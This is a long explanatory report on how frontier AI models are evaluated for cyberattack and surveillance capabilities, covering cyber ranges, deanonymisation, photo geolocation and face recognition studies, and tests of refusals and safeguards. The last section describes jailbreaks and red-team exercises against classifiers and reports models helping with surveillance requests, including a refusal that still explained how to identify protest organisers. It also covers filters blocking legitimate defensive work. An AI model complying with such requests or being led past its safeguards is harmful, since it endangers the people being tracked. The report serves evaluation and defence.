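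In other ways the range may have been harder to attack than most real networks. It was small, with no forgotten old software and no employees to trick, and experts had reviewed its security. Many real businesses are slow to install updates, according to the UK survey cited by Murphy and Stone. The range also ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services, so it is unclear how well the result applies to them. The result is good evidence that the two models can break into an ordinary company that isn't watching its network, and weaker evidence about well-staffed organisations such as large banks.

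AISI took five months to design, build and secure the Zero Energy range, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." At this pace, a test can take longer to build than it stays useful. A range that a model solves every time can measure that model's successors only by their speed and cost, so AISI now needs a harder one.

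### The software around the model

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that connects it to tools, stores its notes and makes it try again after a failure. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models.

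Tests that give every model the same basic harness may therefore compare models fairly but underestimate what each could do for a determined attacker. AISI similarly says that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could all improve on the Zero Energy results.

Booz Allen's finding also weakens the case for relying on restricted access to the best models. If attackers can make up most of the difference with inexpensive software, keeping the top model from them gains defenders less time than the rankings suggest. This would matter most for open-weight models, because an attacker can attach any harness to one without its developer knowing.

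### Defenders, stealth and the choice of victim

An attacker on a real network has to get in and avoid detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the AI security testing company Irregular, measured these skills separately. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85%. On evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

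Both models scored well below the maximum on evasion, so the tests could have detected progress if there had been any. GPT-6 Astra reached the maximum on the other two sets of tasks, so the true improvement there may be larger than the difference in scores. If other models showed the same pattern, attackers' ability to break in would be improving faster than their ability to hide, and investment in detection would become more valuable. One company's comparison of two models isn't enough to establish that the pattern holds more widely.

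Stealth also affects how to interpret success rates. An attacker who fails in a range without defenders loses only time and computing power, but a failed attempt on a network with a security team may set off an alarm and lead the team to block the next attempt. Some research ranges include active defenders, which makes their results a better guide to attacks on organisations with staff who watch for intrusions.

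Irregular and AISI also seem to disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra can break into well-defended targets. Irregular concluded that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", but it broke into AISI's hardened network, Zero Energy, in every run that finished. Both findings could be right, because Zero Energy lacked some protections that a fully hardened network would have, and evaluators have no agreed standard for what counts as hardened. This matters because OpenAI uses the term to define its "Critical" level of cyber risk, which includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's decision to place both Astra models at that level.

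Ranges also test only part of a crime. The evaluators choose the target and the objective, and the test ends when the model has control. A criminal has to decide whom to attack, turn the access into money and avoid arrest. The Enron experiment by Carlini and colleagues suggests that AI may help with some of this. But success in a range is no evidence that a model can manage a profitable crime from start to finish, or that its user would avoid getting caught.

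### Help for human attackers

Most of these tests measure what a model does alone, not how much it increases what a person can do (uplift). AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker.

A controlled study could measure this directly. Researchers would randomly divide people of similar skill into two groups and give both the same range and the same amount of time. Both groups could use search engines and ordinary hacking tools, but only one could use the model. For novices, the researchers would mainly compare how many in each group completed an attack. Most experts might complete it in either group, so the researchers would need to compare how long they took or how many networks they could attack in a week. The novice comparison would measure capability uplift and the expert comparison would measure throughput uplift, the two forms that Rodriguez and colleagues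 distinguish.

The Zero Energy result is indirect evidence that AI could help novices a great deal. The models needed only an objective, so the person giving it would not have had to understand the attack. But AISI's staff had already provided the tools, the connection to the network and a version of the model that would not refuse. A novice would need to arrange all of this, so a study that provided it to participants would overestimate what they could do outside the laboratory.

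As models become able to finish attacks alone, the results of such studies will depend mostly on whether people can obtain the model and start it, and less on how well they understand and apply its advice. Access will then be the main limit on unskilled attackers, so safeguards will matter more.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Exploit benchmarks generally consist of flaws that somebody has already found, because evaluators need a way to check the answer. This makes them poor tests of whether a model can discover an entirely new kind of weakness. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced such a discovery in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them.

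Anthropic and OpenAI say the encryption flaws their models found are in the mathematics itself and have always existed. The companies reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates, and they did not name the affected algorithms. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that their statement leaves open whether the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures is affected.

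Official descriptions of the danger differ. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies likewise said in a statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. But The Rupture Brief reports that a separate NSA notice that day described the discoveries as a significant threat to the cryptography that guards sensitive information. These statements would be compatible if only a few well-funded attackers could use the weaknesses, and only against selected targets. Outsiders can't tell whether this is true without knowing the algorithms.

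Anthropic and OpenAI defend the research by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that other laboratories would make similar discoveries anyway. The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Those officials have mixed interests, because the NSA both collects intelligence and protects government networks.

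Weak mathematics takes longer to fix than a programming error, which the program's maker can correct. Everyone who uses the mathematics has to switch to a different method, and two computers can communicate by the new method only if both support it. The post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, already provide a replacement and are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies say that these standards rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to complete their own switch several years from now but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

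Switching protects only future messages. If the weaknesses affect encryption, anyone who learns to exploit them could still read encrypted traffic they have already recorded. Governments that intercept communications in bulk probably hold the most recorded traffic, so a weakness found while testing what models can do in cyberattacks could also expand surveillance.

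## Tests of what AI can do in surveillance

Evaluators can easily tell whether a model has broken into a computer. In a surveillance test, the model has to give a fact about a person, such as a name, a location or an illness, and evaluators can check the answer only if they already know the fact. They rarely know such facts about people who are trying to hide them. Researchers have therefore looked for people whose secrets are already public, or have invented people.

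### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues published the main experiment on deanonymisation, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, in February 2026. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site for people in technology, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew their real names. A language model then summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and social media handles, but left details such as institutions and interests.

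The researchers gave each summary to an AI agent, a model that could run its own web searches, and asked it to identify the person. It correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of its identifications were correct. In nearly all the other cases it gave no name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

They also tried the agent on interviews in which scientists had told Anthropic how they use AI. Anthropic had published the transcripts with some details removed. The agent gave names for 11 of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research. The researchers had no answer key for this test, but they judged nine of the names to be right.

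The researchers couldn't tell how much of the agent's success came from the model, because the agent relied on commercial search engines. So they built a second system in which they could measure each step separately. First, a language model turns everything an account has posted into a short biography. The system then converts each biography into a list of numbers, so that similar biographies have similar numbers, and finds the closest candidates. A model compares these candidates and picks one or none, and a stronger model checks the choice. Finally, the model outputs a confidence level, and the attacker discards any match below a chosen threshold. This raises precision but lowers recall.

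The researchers gave this system 987 LinkedIn profiles and asked it to find each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. For comparison, they adapted a well-known older method that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov developed to match anonymous Netflix ratings with public film reviews.

| Method | People found at 90% precision | People found at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older matching method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
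| Biographies and search for the closest candidates | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| The same, with a model reasoning over the candidates | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Reasoning roughly doubles the number of people an attacker finds if the attacker accepts one wrong name in ten, and multiplies it by ten if the attacker accepts only one in a hundred. Search can find people who resemble the target but is bad at telling a close resemblance from a true match.

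Part of the jump from 0.1% to 45.1% comes from a weak baseline, because the older method was designed for tables of ratings. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared that method with language models on the Netflix data, using pools of 1,000 users. When the attacker knew roughly how and when someone had rated eight films, the older method found the right user 98% of the time and GPT-5 99%. With only two films, the older method succeeded 56% to 60% of the time, GPT-5 79% and Claude 4.5 53%. Language models therefore add little when the data is plentiful and already in a table, but much more when it is ordinary writing, which older software could hardly use.

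Neither comparison includes a human investigator, though people have always been able to use ordinary writing in investigations. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their agent does in minutes what could take a person hours. If so, the gain is mainly in how much work can be done in a given time.

### People who want to stay hidden

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts to their real names are probably easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous. They therefore ran another test without such links, in which they split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, with a one-year gap between them, and treated the parts as separate accounts. The full system matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. This test has a different bias, because two parts of one account are more alike than a person's official account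 and their secret one.

How much a person has written also matters. In a test on film discussions, the system had to match two accounts belonging to the same user. At 90% precision, it found only 3% of users who had mentioned just one film in both accounts, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who posts rarely and on one subject still has considerable protection.

The researchers argue that the bias inflates the number of people found but not the rate of wrong guesses. Even if they are right, the names the agent gives would be less reliable without the bias. If it had correctly named only 50 of the 338 Hacker News users and still made 25 mistakes, its precision would have fallen from 90% to 67%.

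Results also get worse when few of the targets have a true match. An attacker who compares a forum's members with a list of a company's employees will find that most members don't work there. Let *π* be the share of accounts that do have a match on the list. Of these, the attacker names a share *t* correctly and a share *m* wrongly. Of the accounts without a match, a share *f* get a name anyway. The share of names that are correct is then

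*Precision = πt / (πt + πm + (1 − π)f)*

Suppose *t* is 50%, *m* is 5% and *f* is 1%. If every account has a match, 91% of the names are correct. This falls to 78% if one account in ten has a match, and to 32% if one in a hundred does. The reason is the same as when screening ten million people for 1,000 targets flags many innocent people. The attacker can restore precision by requiring more confidence in each match, but will then find fewer people.

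Lermen and colleagues calculate that a simpler version of their system would still find 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. The data can't really support this claim, because the system would have to give a false name to no more than about one in a million unmatched accounts, and the researchers tested only about 5,000. Even if the system made no mistakes on those, its true error rate could be as high as 0.06%, and then fewer than 2% of the names it gave would be correct.

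The share of targets the system finds falls slowly as the list of candidates grows. With 1,000 Hacker News users to choose from, it found 68% of its targets at 90% precision, and with 89,000 it found 55%. If the trend continued, it would find about 45% among a million.

### Agents that investigate a person

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) avoided the shortage of known answers by using generated interviews. The researchers chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to a web page about themselves. A language model used facts from those pages to write an interview with each person about AI at work, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. Human judges shown a mix of generated and real interviews could not tell them apart.

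The researchers tested 15 combinations of models and settings. The best five named 47% to 48% of the people, and two of those five used open-weight models. For the six strongest combinations that could search the web, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the names the models marked as high-confidence. An attacker could therefore discard most of the wrong names by keeping only the high-confidence ones, without checking any of them.

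Three open-weight models could identify 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web, because they had learned about those people in training. Taking down a web page does not remove what existing models have learned from it.

These rates apply to people who have publicised themselves. Wen and Li also tried to identify the people in all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, which cover many occupations, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) used a similar method and traced 53 of the interviews to one person or a small group. Both counts leave out correct guesses that the researchers couldn't confirm, so the true figures may be higher. Still, the contrast with 48% suggests an interview alone is not enough to identify most people who have little about themselves online.

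More detailed records are more dangerous. In 2006 the internet company AOL released its users' search histories without their names. Ko and colleagues selected 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, and gave them to an agent with web access. The agent produced ten identities that the researchers could confirm. Linking a history to a name also links that person to any searches in it about debt, illness or divorce.

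Other agents start from a known person and collect public information about them. Lermen and colleagues describe an experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues in which agents produced comprehensive profiles of 88% of their targets. The agents then used the profiles to write phishing emails, which people clicked on about as often as those written by human experts.

### Reading traits from ordinary writing

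The operator of a surveillance system may already know who people are and want to learn more about them. An insurer might want to know which of its customers are ill, and a government might want to know who opposes it. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could use people's online posts to infer their location, occupation and income. The models used clues that a skilled reader would also notice, so their main effect was to lower the cost of making these inferences.

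In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) retested Staab's method with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It was right 89% of the time about eight traits of invented users, including income and place of birth. It scored 92% on 208 real Reddit users, for whom the researchers had reliable labels only for age and sex. The scoring was fairly generous, since an age range counted as correct if it included the true age. The researchers' own method was slightly less accurate but traced each inference to particular posts, typically about 3% of what the user had written. A person could use such a tool to find and delete the few posts that reveal the most.

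Language models can also infer people's political views from posts about other subjects. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 2,000 active members of a Republican and a Democratic forum on Reddit. From their comments on non-political topics alone, GPT-4o scored 0.80, where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. On a debating site the score was 0.69. The Reddit users were committed partisans and the model had only two parties to choose from, so moderates would probably be harder to classify.

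*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's first guess about a mental health trait was right 74.6% of the time, and that one of its first three guesses was right 95.3% of the time. The first-guess figure is the better guide to the risk, because three guesses can include a large share of the possible answers when a question has only a few. For example, the model's first guess about how often people received emotional support was right 39.6% of the time, but one of its first three was right 81.1% of the time.

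### Locating photographs

A photograph can reveal where someone lives even after its hidden location data has been deleted. For *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 525 outdoor photos from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the place. Google's Gemini 3 Flash placed 26% of them within one kilometre of the right spot and 58% within 25 kilometres, for about 17 cents per photo. General features such as climate and vegetation narrowed down the region, while small local details usually settled the exact place.

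How accurately AI models can tell where a photo was taken depends heavily on the type of photo. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*. The models did poorly on generic street views but reached 61% accuracy on images like those people post on social media.

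Models are much worse at confirming that a photo was taken at a particular address. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked five models whether street photos were taken within 150 metres of a claimed place. None could reliably separate true claims from false ones, and when a model accepted a false claim, it was usually at least 80% confident. If the image contained few clues and the user named a nearby place, the model tended to repeat that place. A stalker who suspects an address could therefore get a confident but unreliable confirmation, which would endanger whoever lives there.

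Shi and colleagues also built a defence, which changes a few revealing details in a photo so that it appears to have been taken somewhere else. With the defence, Gemini located 4% of photos to within a kilometre, down from 26%. The defence still worked, though less well, against attackers who looked for conflicting clues. It has the same weaknesses as Fawkes and LowKey, the programs that alter faces.

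### Recognising faces

Face recognition has the longest record of independent testing. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes verification, which checks whether two photos show the same person, from identification, which searches a database for one face. Companies submit their programs to NIST, which tests them on large collections of photos that it keeps private so developers can't tune them to those photos.

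The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises the results of face recognition tests. In 2025 the best identification program missed about one in 2,000 people when searching for a police mugshot among 1.6 million others, and gave a false match in about one search in 300. Error rates have roughly halved every two years. In March 2026 the best program for comparing pairs of mugshots missed one true match in 500, at a setting that allowed one false match in a million comparisons.

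But mugshots are well lit and taken from the front. When the best mugshot program matched photos from a kiosk with photos from visa applications, it missed about one person in 30. Surveillance cameras produce even worse images, and NIST's tests of how accuracy varies between groups of people exclude them. Nobody has a large collection of such images with known identities to test on. We therefore know less about how accurate face recognition is in uses that resemble surveillance than at passport gates.

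Larger databases also cause more mistakes, because they contain more lookalikes. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites tests in which accuracy fell by about the same amount each time the database grew tenfold. Lermen and colleagues found the same pattern in their search for Hacker News accounts.

Face recognition makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the ten best programs in NIST's tests gave about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. The chief scientist of one face recognition company says the difference between racial groups is about 1.5 times in practice. The two figures may differ because NIST's photos come from different countries, and the cameras and the rate of labelling errors vary between them. But the company, unlike NIST,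 has an interest in the lower figure.

### Gaps compared with cyber testing

NIST's face recognition programme shows that a government body can test a surveillance technology for years and publish the results. Its purpose is narrower than that of AISI's cyber ranges, because it gives buyers a measure of a product's accuracy, while AISI tries to establish what an attacker could do with a model. Participation in NIST's programme is voluntary. A face recognition test also can't show what happens when a language model links a face to a name, a set of posts and a list of friends.

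Researchers have begun to build shared tests for language models. Ko and colleagues released InferLink, a set of invented records in which they can vary the type of clue and the wording of the request. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) introduced SurveilBench, which measures whether an agent asked to summarise a user's documents reports the user to someone else. Wen and Li are designing a service that would let other researchers run AgentDoxx without seeing the transcripts.

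These tests cover separate parts of surveillance, whereas a cyber range covers a whole attack. An equivalent for surveillance would give a model an invented town with cameras, phone records and social media accounts, and ask it to find the organisers of a protest. Such a test could show whether errors cancel out or accumulate from one stage to the next. For example, a system that links the wrong account to a person will then infer that person's politics from a stranger's posts.

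Evidence on uplift is limited. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 was much better than non-experts at locating privacy-sensitive photos. That study compares a model with people, so it doesn't measure uplift, which is how much the model improves what people can already do. A non-expert who can use a search engine and street-level imagery might close much of the gap.

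Wen and Li want developers to test for re-identification before they release a model. Developers would then need to set a capability threshold. For cyberattacks, the ability to break into a well-defended network is an obvious threshold. A threshold for surveillance is harder to set, because it is harder to judge whether identifying 48% of people who publicize themselves is worse than identifying 3% of everyone.

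These gaps exist partly because privacy researchers have focused on personal information leaking from training data. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that most research on language models and privacy concerned such leaks, and that malicious use had received less attention.

### Why surveillance is hard to test

A realistic deanonymisation test exposes a real person, whereas an attack on a cyber range affects only AISI's own machines, which it can reset after every attempt. Ko and colleagues note that anonymised records with known identities are scarce and risky to release. Lermen and colleagues therefore withheld their code and data, which protects the people in the data but makes the results harder to check. *Where on Earth?* (2025), a test of photo location, leaves out images that contain personal information. These precautions are reasonable, but they remove some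 of the material a stalker would care about most.

Researchers could pay volunteers to let a model look for their secret accounts. But whistleblowers and people hiding from a violent partner would be the least likely to volunteer, so even a well-funded study would mostly measure the risk to people who have less to fear.

Surveillance also relies on ordinary skills such as summarising, searching and comparing documents. Anthropic could avoid training Opus 5 directly on offensive hacking tasks, but a developer can't leave out these skills without ruining the product. Ko and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 a harmless analysis task that didn't ask it to identify anyone, and it still linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. A higher score on a surveillance test may therefore show only that a model has become better at reading and searching in general.

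Hussain and Vincent point out that the range of possible surveillance requests is effectively unlimited, so no list of test questions can cover it, and a model's success rate on any fixed set is little evidence of its overall ability. Cyber tests have a similar problem, but a cyber evaluator can at least define success as control of a machine that the attacker had no permission to enter.

Surveillance has no such definition, because the harm depends on who uses the result. Police in New Delhi have used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The same accuracy would help a government identify demonstrators. A better score can therefore mean less harm or more, because greater accuracy protects people from false matches but also exposes people who have good reason to hide.

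The user also determines what data the model gets. Most of these experiments used public posts, web pages and photos, the kind of data a stalker or a small company could obtain. A ministry could add phone records, tax files and camera footage, which would probably let the same model identify far more people. To measure that risk directly, evaluators would need access to the kind of databases that states keep secret.

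## Tests of refusals and safeguards

To test a safeguard, evaluators leave the model's protections on, send requests that it shouldn't help with, and count how often it helps anyway. They also send harmless requests to check that the model doesn't refuse those too. Anthropic uses both trained refusals and classifiers against cyberattacks, but its published tests on surveillance mostly measure what the model refuses without classifiers.

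### Anthropic's cyber classifiers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a two-stage filter. First, a probe uses the model's internal activity, the numbers the model computes while processing a text, to flag conversations related to hacking. The probe takes little compute, so it can screen all traffic. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the results of both stages together determine whether the filter blocks them.

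When the filter blocks a request, most of Anthropic's products have an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. The filter consistently triggered on Anthropic's hacking tests, so the company concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users, has looser restrictions. Anthropic had not opened it to security professionals when it came out in September 2026, but by November organisations could apply to use the next version, Mythos 5.2, for cybersecurity work.

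Passing requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, slightly worsened several scores when Anthropic tested the whole system, because Opus 4.8 is somewhat more likely to misbehave. Anthropic points out that the older model is also less able to do harm.

The filter targets skills that help attackers more than defenders. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the machine-readable versions that companies ship. Defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. The rule makes sense for commercial software, but it protects open-source software less because attackers can read that source code too.

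Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges about hacking and on attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that an agent carries out alone, since these make large-scale abuse possible. The classifiers recognised every harmful example in a test, but real attacks may differ from the examples Anthropic collected.

### Attempts to get past them

A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic looks for jailbreaks with an automated attacker, a model trained without refusals that can call the protected model up to 400 times. The attacker has to achieve a specific goal, such as encrypting a victim's files, inside an isolated test system, and software checks whether it succeeded. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as its predecessor, Fable 5.

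Anthropic also had three outside companies test Fable 5.1's safeguards.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but four with help from a weaker model |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | Nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| Gray Swan, code | 24 files with known flaws | Flaws identified, which the rules allow, but no working exploits |
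| Gray Swan, questions | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful answers to two of the dual-use questions |

The four exploits that testers obtained with a weaker model are the hardest result to interpret. Anthropic notes that the weaker model supplied the critical steps each time, that the testers had to do a lot of manual work, and that each success applied to only one task. It expects that less capable models could have done as well without Fable 5.1, but it doesn't report testing this. It could have given the testers the same tasks and the same amount of time without access to Fable 5.1. If they had still produced four exploits, that would have suggested that the safeguards had kept Fable 5.1 from helping them.

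Tests in which no attack succeeded also have limits. Gray Swan's attacker got no useful answer to any of the 100 harmful questions, but this would still happen about one time in 20 if the true success rate were 3%. An attacker can also keep trying for much longer than the 74 hours of testing, about nine working days.

More skilled testers have done better, though against an earlier model. SC Media reports that AISI tested the launch version of Fable 5 and within a few hours found a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two days, it had extended the jailbreak to malicious multi-step tasks. AISI isn't among the outside testers that Anthropic lists for Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, so the better results for 5.1 may partly reflect who tested it.

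Anthropic says it has found no "critical severity" jailbreak for either model. This is compatible with AISI's success because Anthropic rates severity by how much ability the attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how much human effort an attack still takes, and how easily others could discover the technique. A jailbreak known only to a government team would score low on the last of these. The rating is a reasonable way to decide which problems to fix first, but the absence of a "critical severity" jailbreak doesn't mean the safeguards would stop a hostile government with a team as skilled as AISI's.

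Developers can repair classifiers after somebody breaks them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that in over 99% of cases, a new classifier blocked the technique that led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June 2026. Like a software patch, a repaired classifier protects everyone, but only against attacks its developers know about or can anticipate.

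### The cost to defenders

The filter also blocks legitimate work. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's classifiers will continue to stop some harmless or borderline requests. Most people never ask about hacking, so this mainly affects those who may ask about it often, such as people who repair security flaws for a living.

To measure how often its models block defensive work, Anthropic sampled real conversations about cybersecurity and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, such as those about repairing known flaws or responding to an intrusion. Fable 5.1, the strongest generally available model, blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than the less capable Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking.

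A test of ordinary programming gives another estimate of how much the safeguards reduce performance. TechSpot reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Since the two are the same model, the extra safeguards may have kept Fable 5.1 from completing about one in twelve of the tasks that Mythos 5.1 could do. Some of the gap could be chance.

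A defender who passes Anthropic's vetting can avoid much of this problem. Large security companies can easily prove who they are, but this may be harder for a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program, even if many companies depend on it.

### Surveillance in the developers' own tests

The same system card includes "tracking and surveillance" as a category of simulated conversations. Anthropic's policy experts describe an imaginary user with a harmful aim, another Claude model plays the user, and the conversation gradually moves towards that aim. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Each category has its own marking scheme, so the surveillance score can't be compared with the one for, say, violent extremism.

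Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on tracking and surveillance when Anthropic tested it through the API, which developers use to build a model into their own software. Anthropic's written account gives no figure for the drop. The test ran without a system prompt (instructions a company can give a model before a conversation begins) and without some production safeguards, including real-time probes and the later review of suspicious activity. Users of the finished product may therefore be better protected than the result suggests. Anthropic says that its system prompt for the Claude website and its production safeguards both helped reduce the declines across the categories, but that the system prompt helped most with suicide, child safety and biological weapons.

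The API result still matters, because someone who wants to monitor thousands of people would probably write a program that uses the API instead of typing into the website. In a separate test of single requests in 16 policy areas, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful response to 5.3% of harmful requests without a system prompt, and to 0.5% on the website with Anthropic's system prompt. People who use the API write their own system prompt, and someone building a surveillance tool has no reason to include safety instructions.

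Surveillance appears in several other tests under different names. One scenario in the tests of influence campaigns involves profiling dissidents and activists. A set of 61 malicious coding requests includes requests for malware, attacks that overload websites, and software that monitors people without their consent. Without extra safeguards, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of these malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of legitimate requests.

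Anthropic's closest test of surveillance by an agent is a set of 112 harmful tasks for models that can operate a computer. The tasks cover three areas, one of which is surveillance and unauthorised data collection. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7% of all the tasks, which is equivalent to carrying out 16 of them. Mythos 5 refused the same share, while Opus 5 refused 93.8% and Sonnet 5 refused 84.7%. Anthropic doesn't give separate figures for each area, so it is unclear how many of the failures involved surveillance.

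OpenAI also gives cyber misuse more explicit attention than surveillance. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), its account of the model's risks, OpenAI explained that Astra's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity meant it needed stronger safeguards before release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on refusals and jailbreaks, but none of their headings mentions surveillance, though the general tests with "challenging prompts" may include some surveillance requests. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has separate sections on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) indicates that Anthropic's system card for those models again has a chapter on cybersecurity.

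### Plain requests to ChatGPT

Hussain and Vincent, who are independent researchers, tested surveillance refusals in more detail. They wrote 110 requests covering their seven categories of surveillance help and entered them into ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026, without logging in. Half of the requests were plain and half used jailbreaks. The researchers reviewed every response by hand and judged whether it gave substantive help.

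ChatGPT helped with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the 55 jailbreak requests. The two sets contained different requests, so comparing them doesn't show how much jailbreaks increase compliance. When the researchers added a short jailbreak to the 22 plain requests that had failed, eight of them succeeded.

One of the seven categories, disinformation and censorship, mostly falls outside surveillance as defined here. ChatGPT helped with only four of the 11 plain requests in that category. Without them, it helped with 29 of 44 (66%), so the headline figure slightly understates how often it helped with surveillance. It helped with six of seven plain requests about surveillance infrastructure, such as camera networks, and with all four that combined several types of surveillance.

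Some of these requests could have come from a legitimate customer, such as a transport company monitoring its drivers for fatigue or a city deciding where to place its cameras. Others were much more clearly illegitimate. ChatGPT described how to install hidden microphones in an apartment, and it designed a product to estimate which employees were likely to file complaints. When asked for an AI tool to suppress protests, it said it couldn't help with identifying dissidents, but then described how such a system would identify organisers.

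Automated scoring can miss this last kind of response. Hussain and Vincent found four cases in which ChatGPT refused but still supplied code for a narrower version of the request. Two automated classifiers often used to score such tests rated all four as largely harmless. Across all the plain requests, however, one of the classifiers counted 57% as successful, close to the 60% from human scoring. Automated scoring may therefore be good enough for estimating an overall rate but not for finding every dangerous answer.

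The 60% doesn't measure the chance that ChatGPT will help with a surveillance request, because the researchers developed their prompts by trial and error to bring out a wide range of responses, not to represent what people ask. They ran each prompt only once, apart from the second attempts with a jailbreak, and one person did all the primary scoring. Two language models that scored the same responses agreed with that person between 84.5% and 95.5% of the time. OpenAI's website didn't disclose which model version answered, so nobody can repeat the study exactly or tell whether later models do better.

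The study also didn't measure uplift. Hussain and Vincent accept that much of the information is available in manuals and online forums, but argue that a chatbot makes it more useful by combining it, adapting it to the user's situation and answering follow-up questions. This is plausible for a small police force or an employer without technical staff, but less so for a state that already employs surveillance engineers. A comparison with people using only web search would help settle the question.

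Hussain and Vincent describe SocialHarmBench as a set of 585 prompts in seven areas, including surveillance and monitoring, with examples from 34 countries. It excludes any request that could plausibly be innocent. This makes scoring simple, since the model should refuse every prompt, but it also removes the requests that are hardest to handle. Hussain and Vincent's own study includes such requests, so it comes closer to what a real operator might ask, but a refusal would not always have been the right answer.

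### Routine work on software for repression

Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested in March 2026 whether five leading models would help with authoritarian requests. Its 138 scenarios include mass surveillance, but also disinformation, weakening the courts and hiding an AI model's safety problems from inspectors. Some requests come from governments and others from AI companies that want to target their critics. The requests have six levels of difficulty. They start with open requests, move to ones phrased in euphemisms or spread over a conversation, and end with routine edits to software built for repression.

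Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every open request. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them, Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. When the request was an ordinary change to existing code, all five models complied almost every time, even though the code made its purpose obvious. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in the database of a social credit system, which scores citizens on their behaviour.

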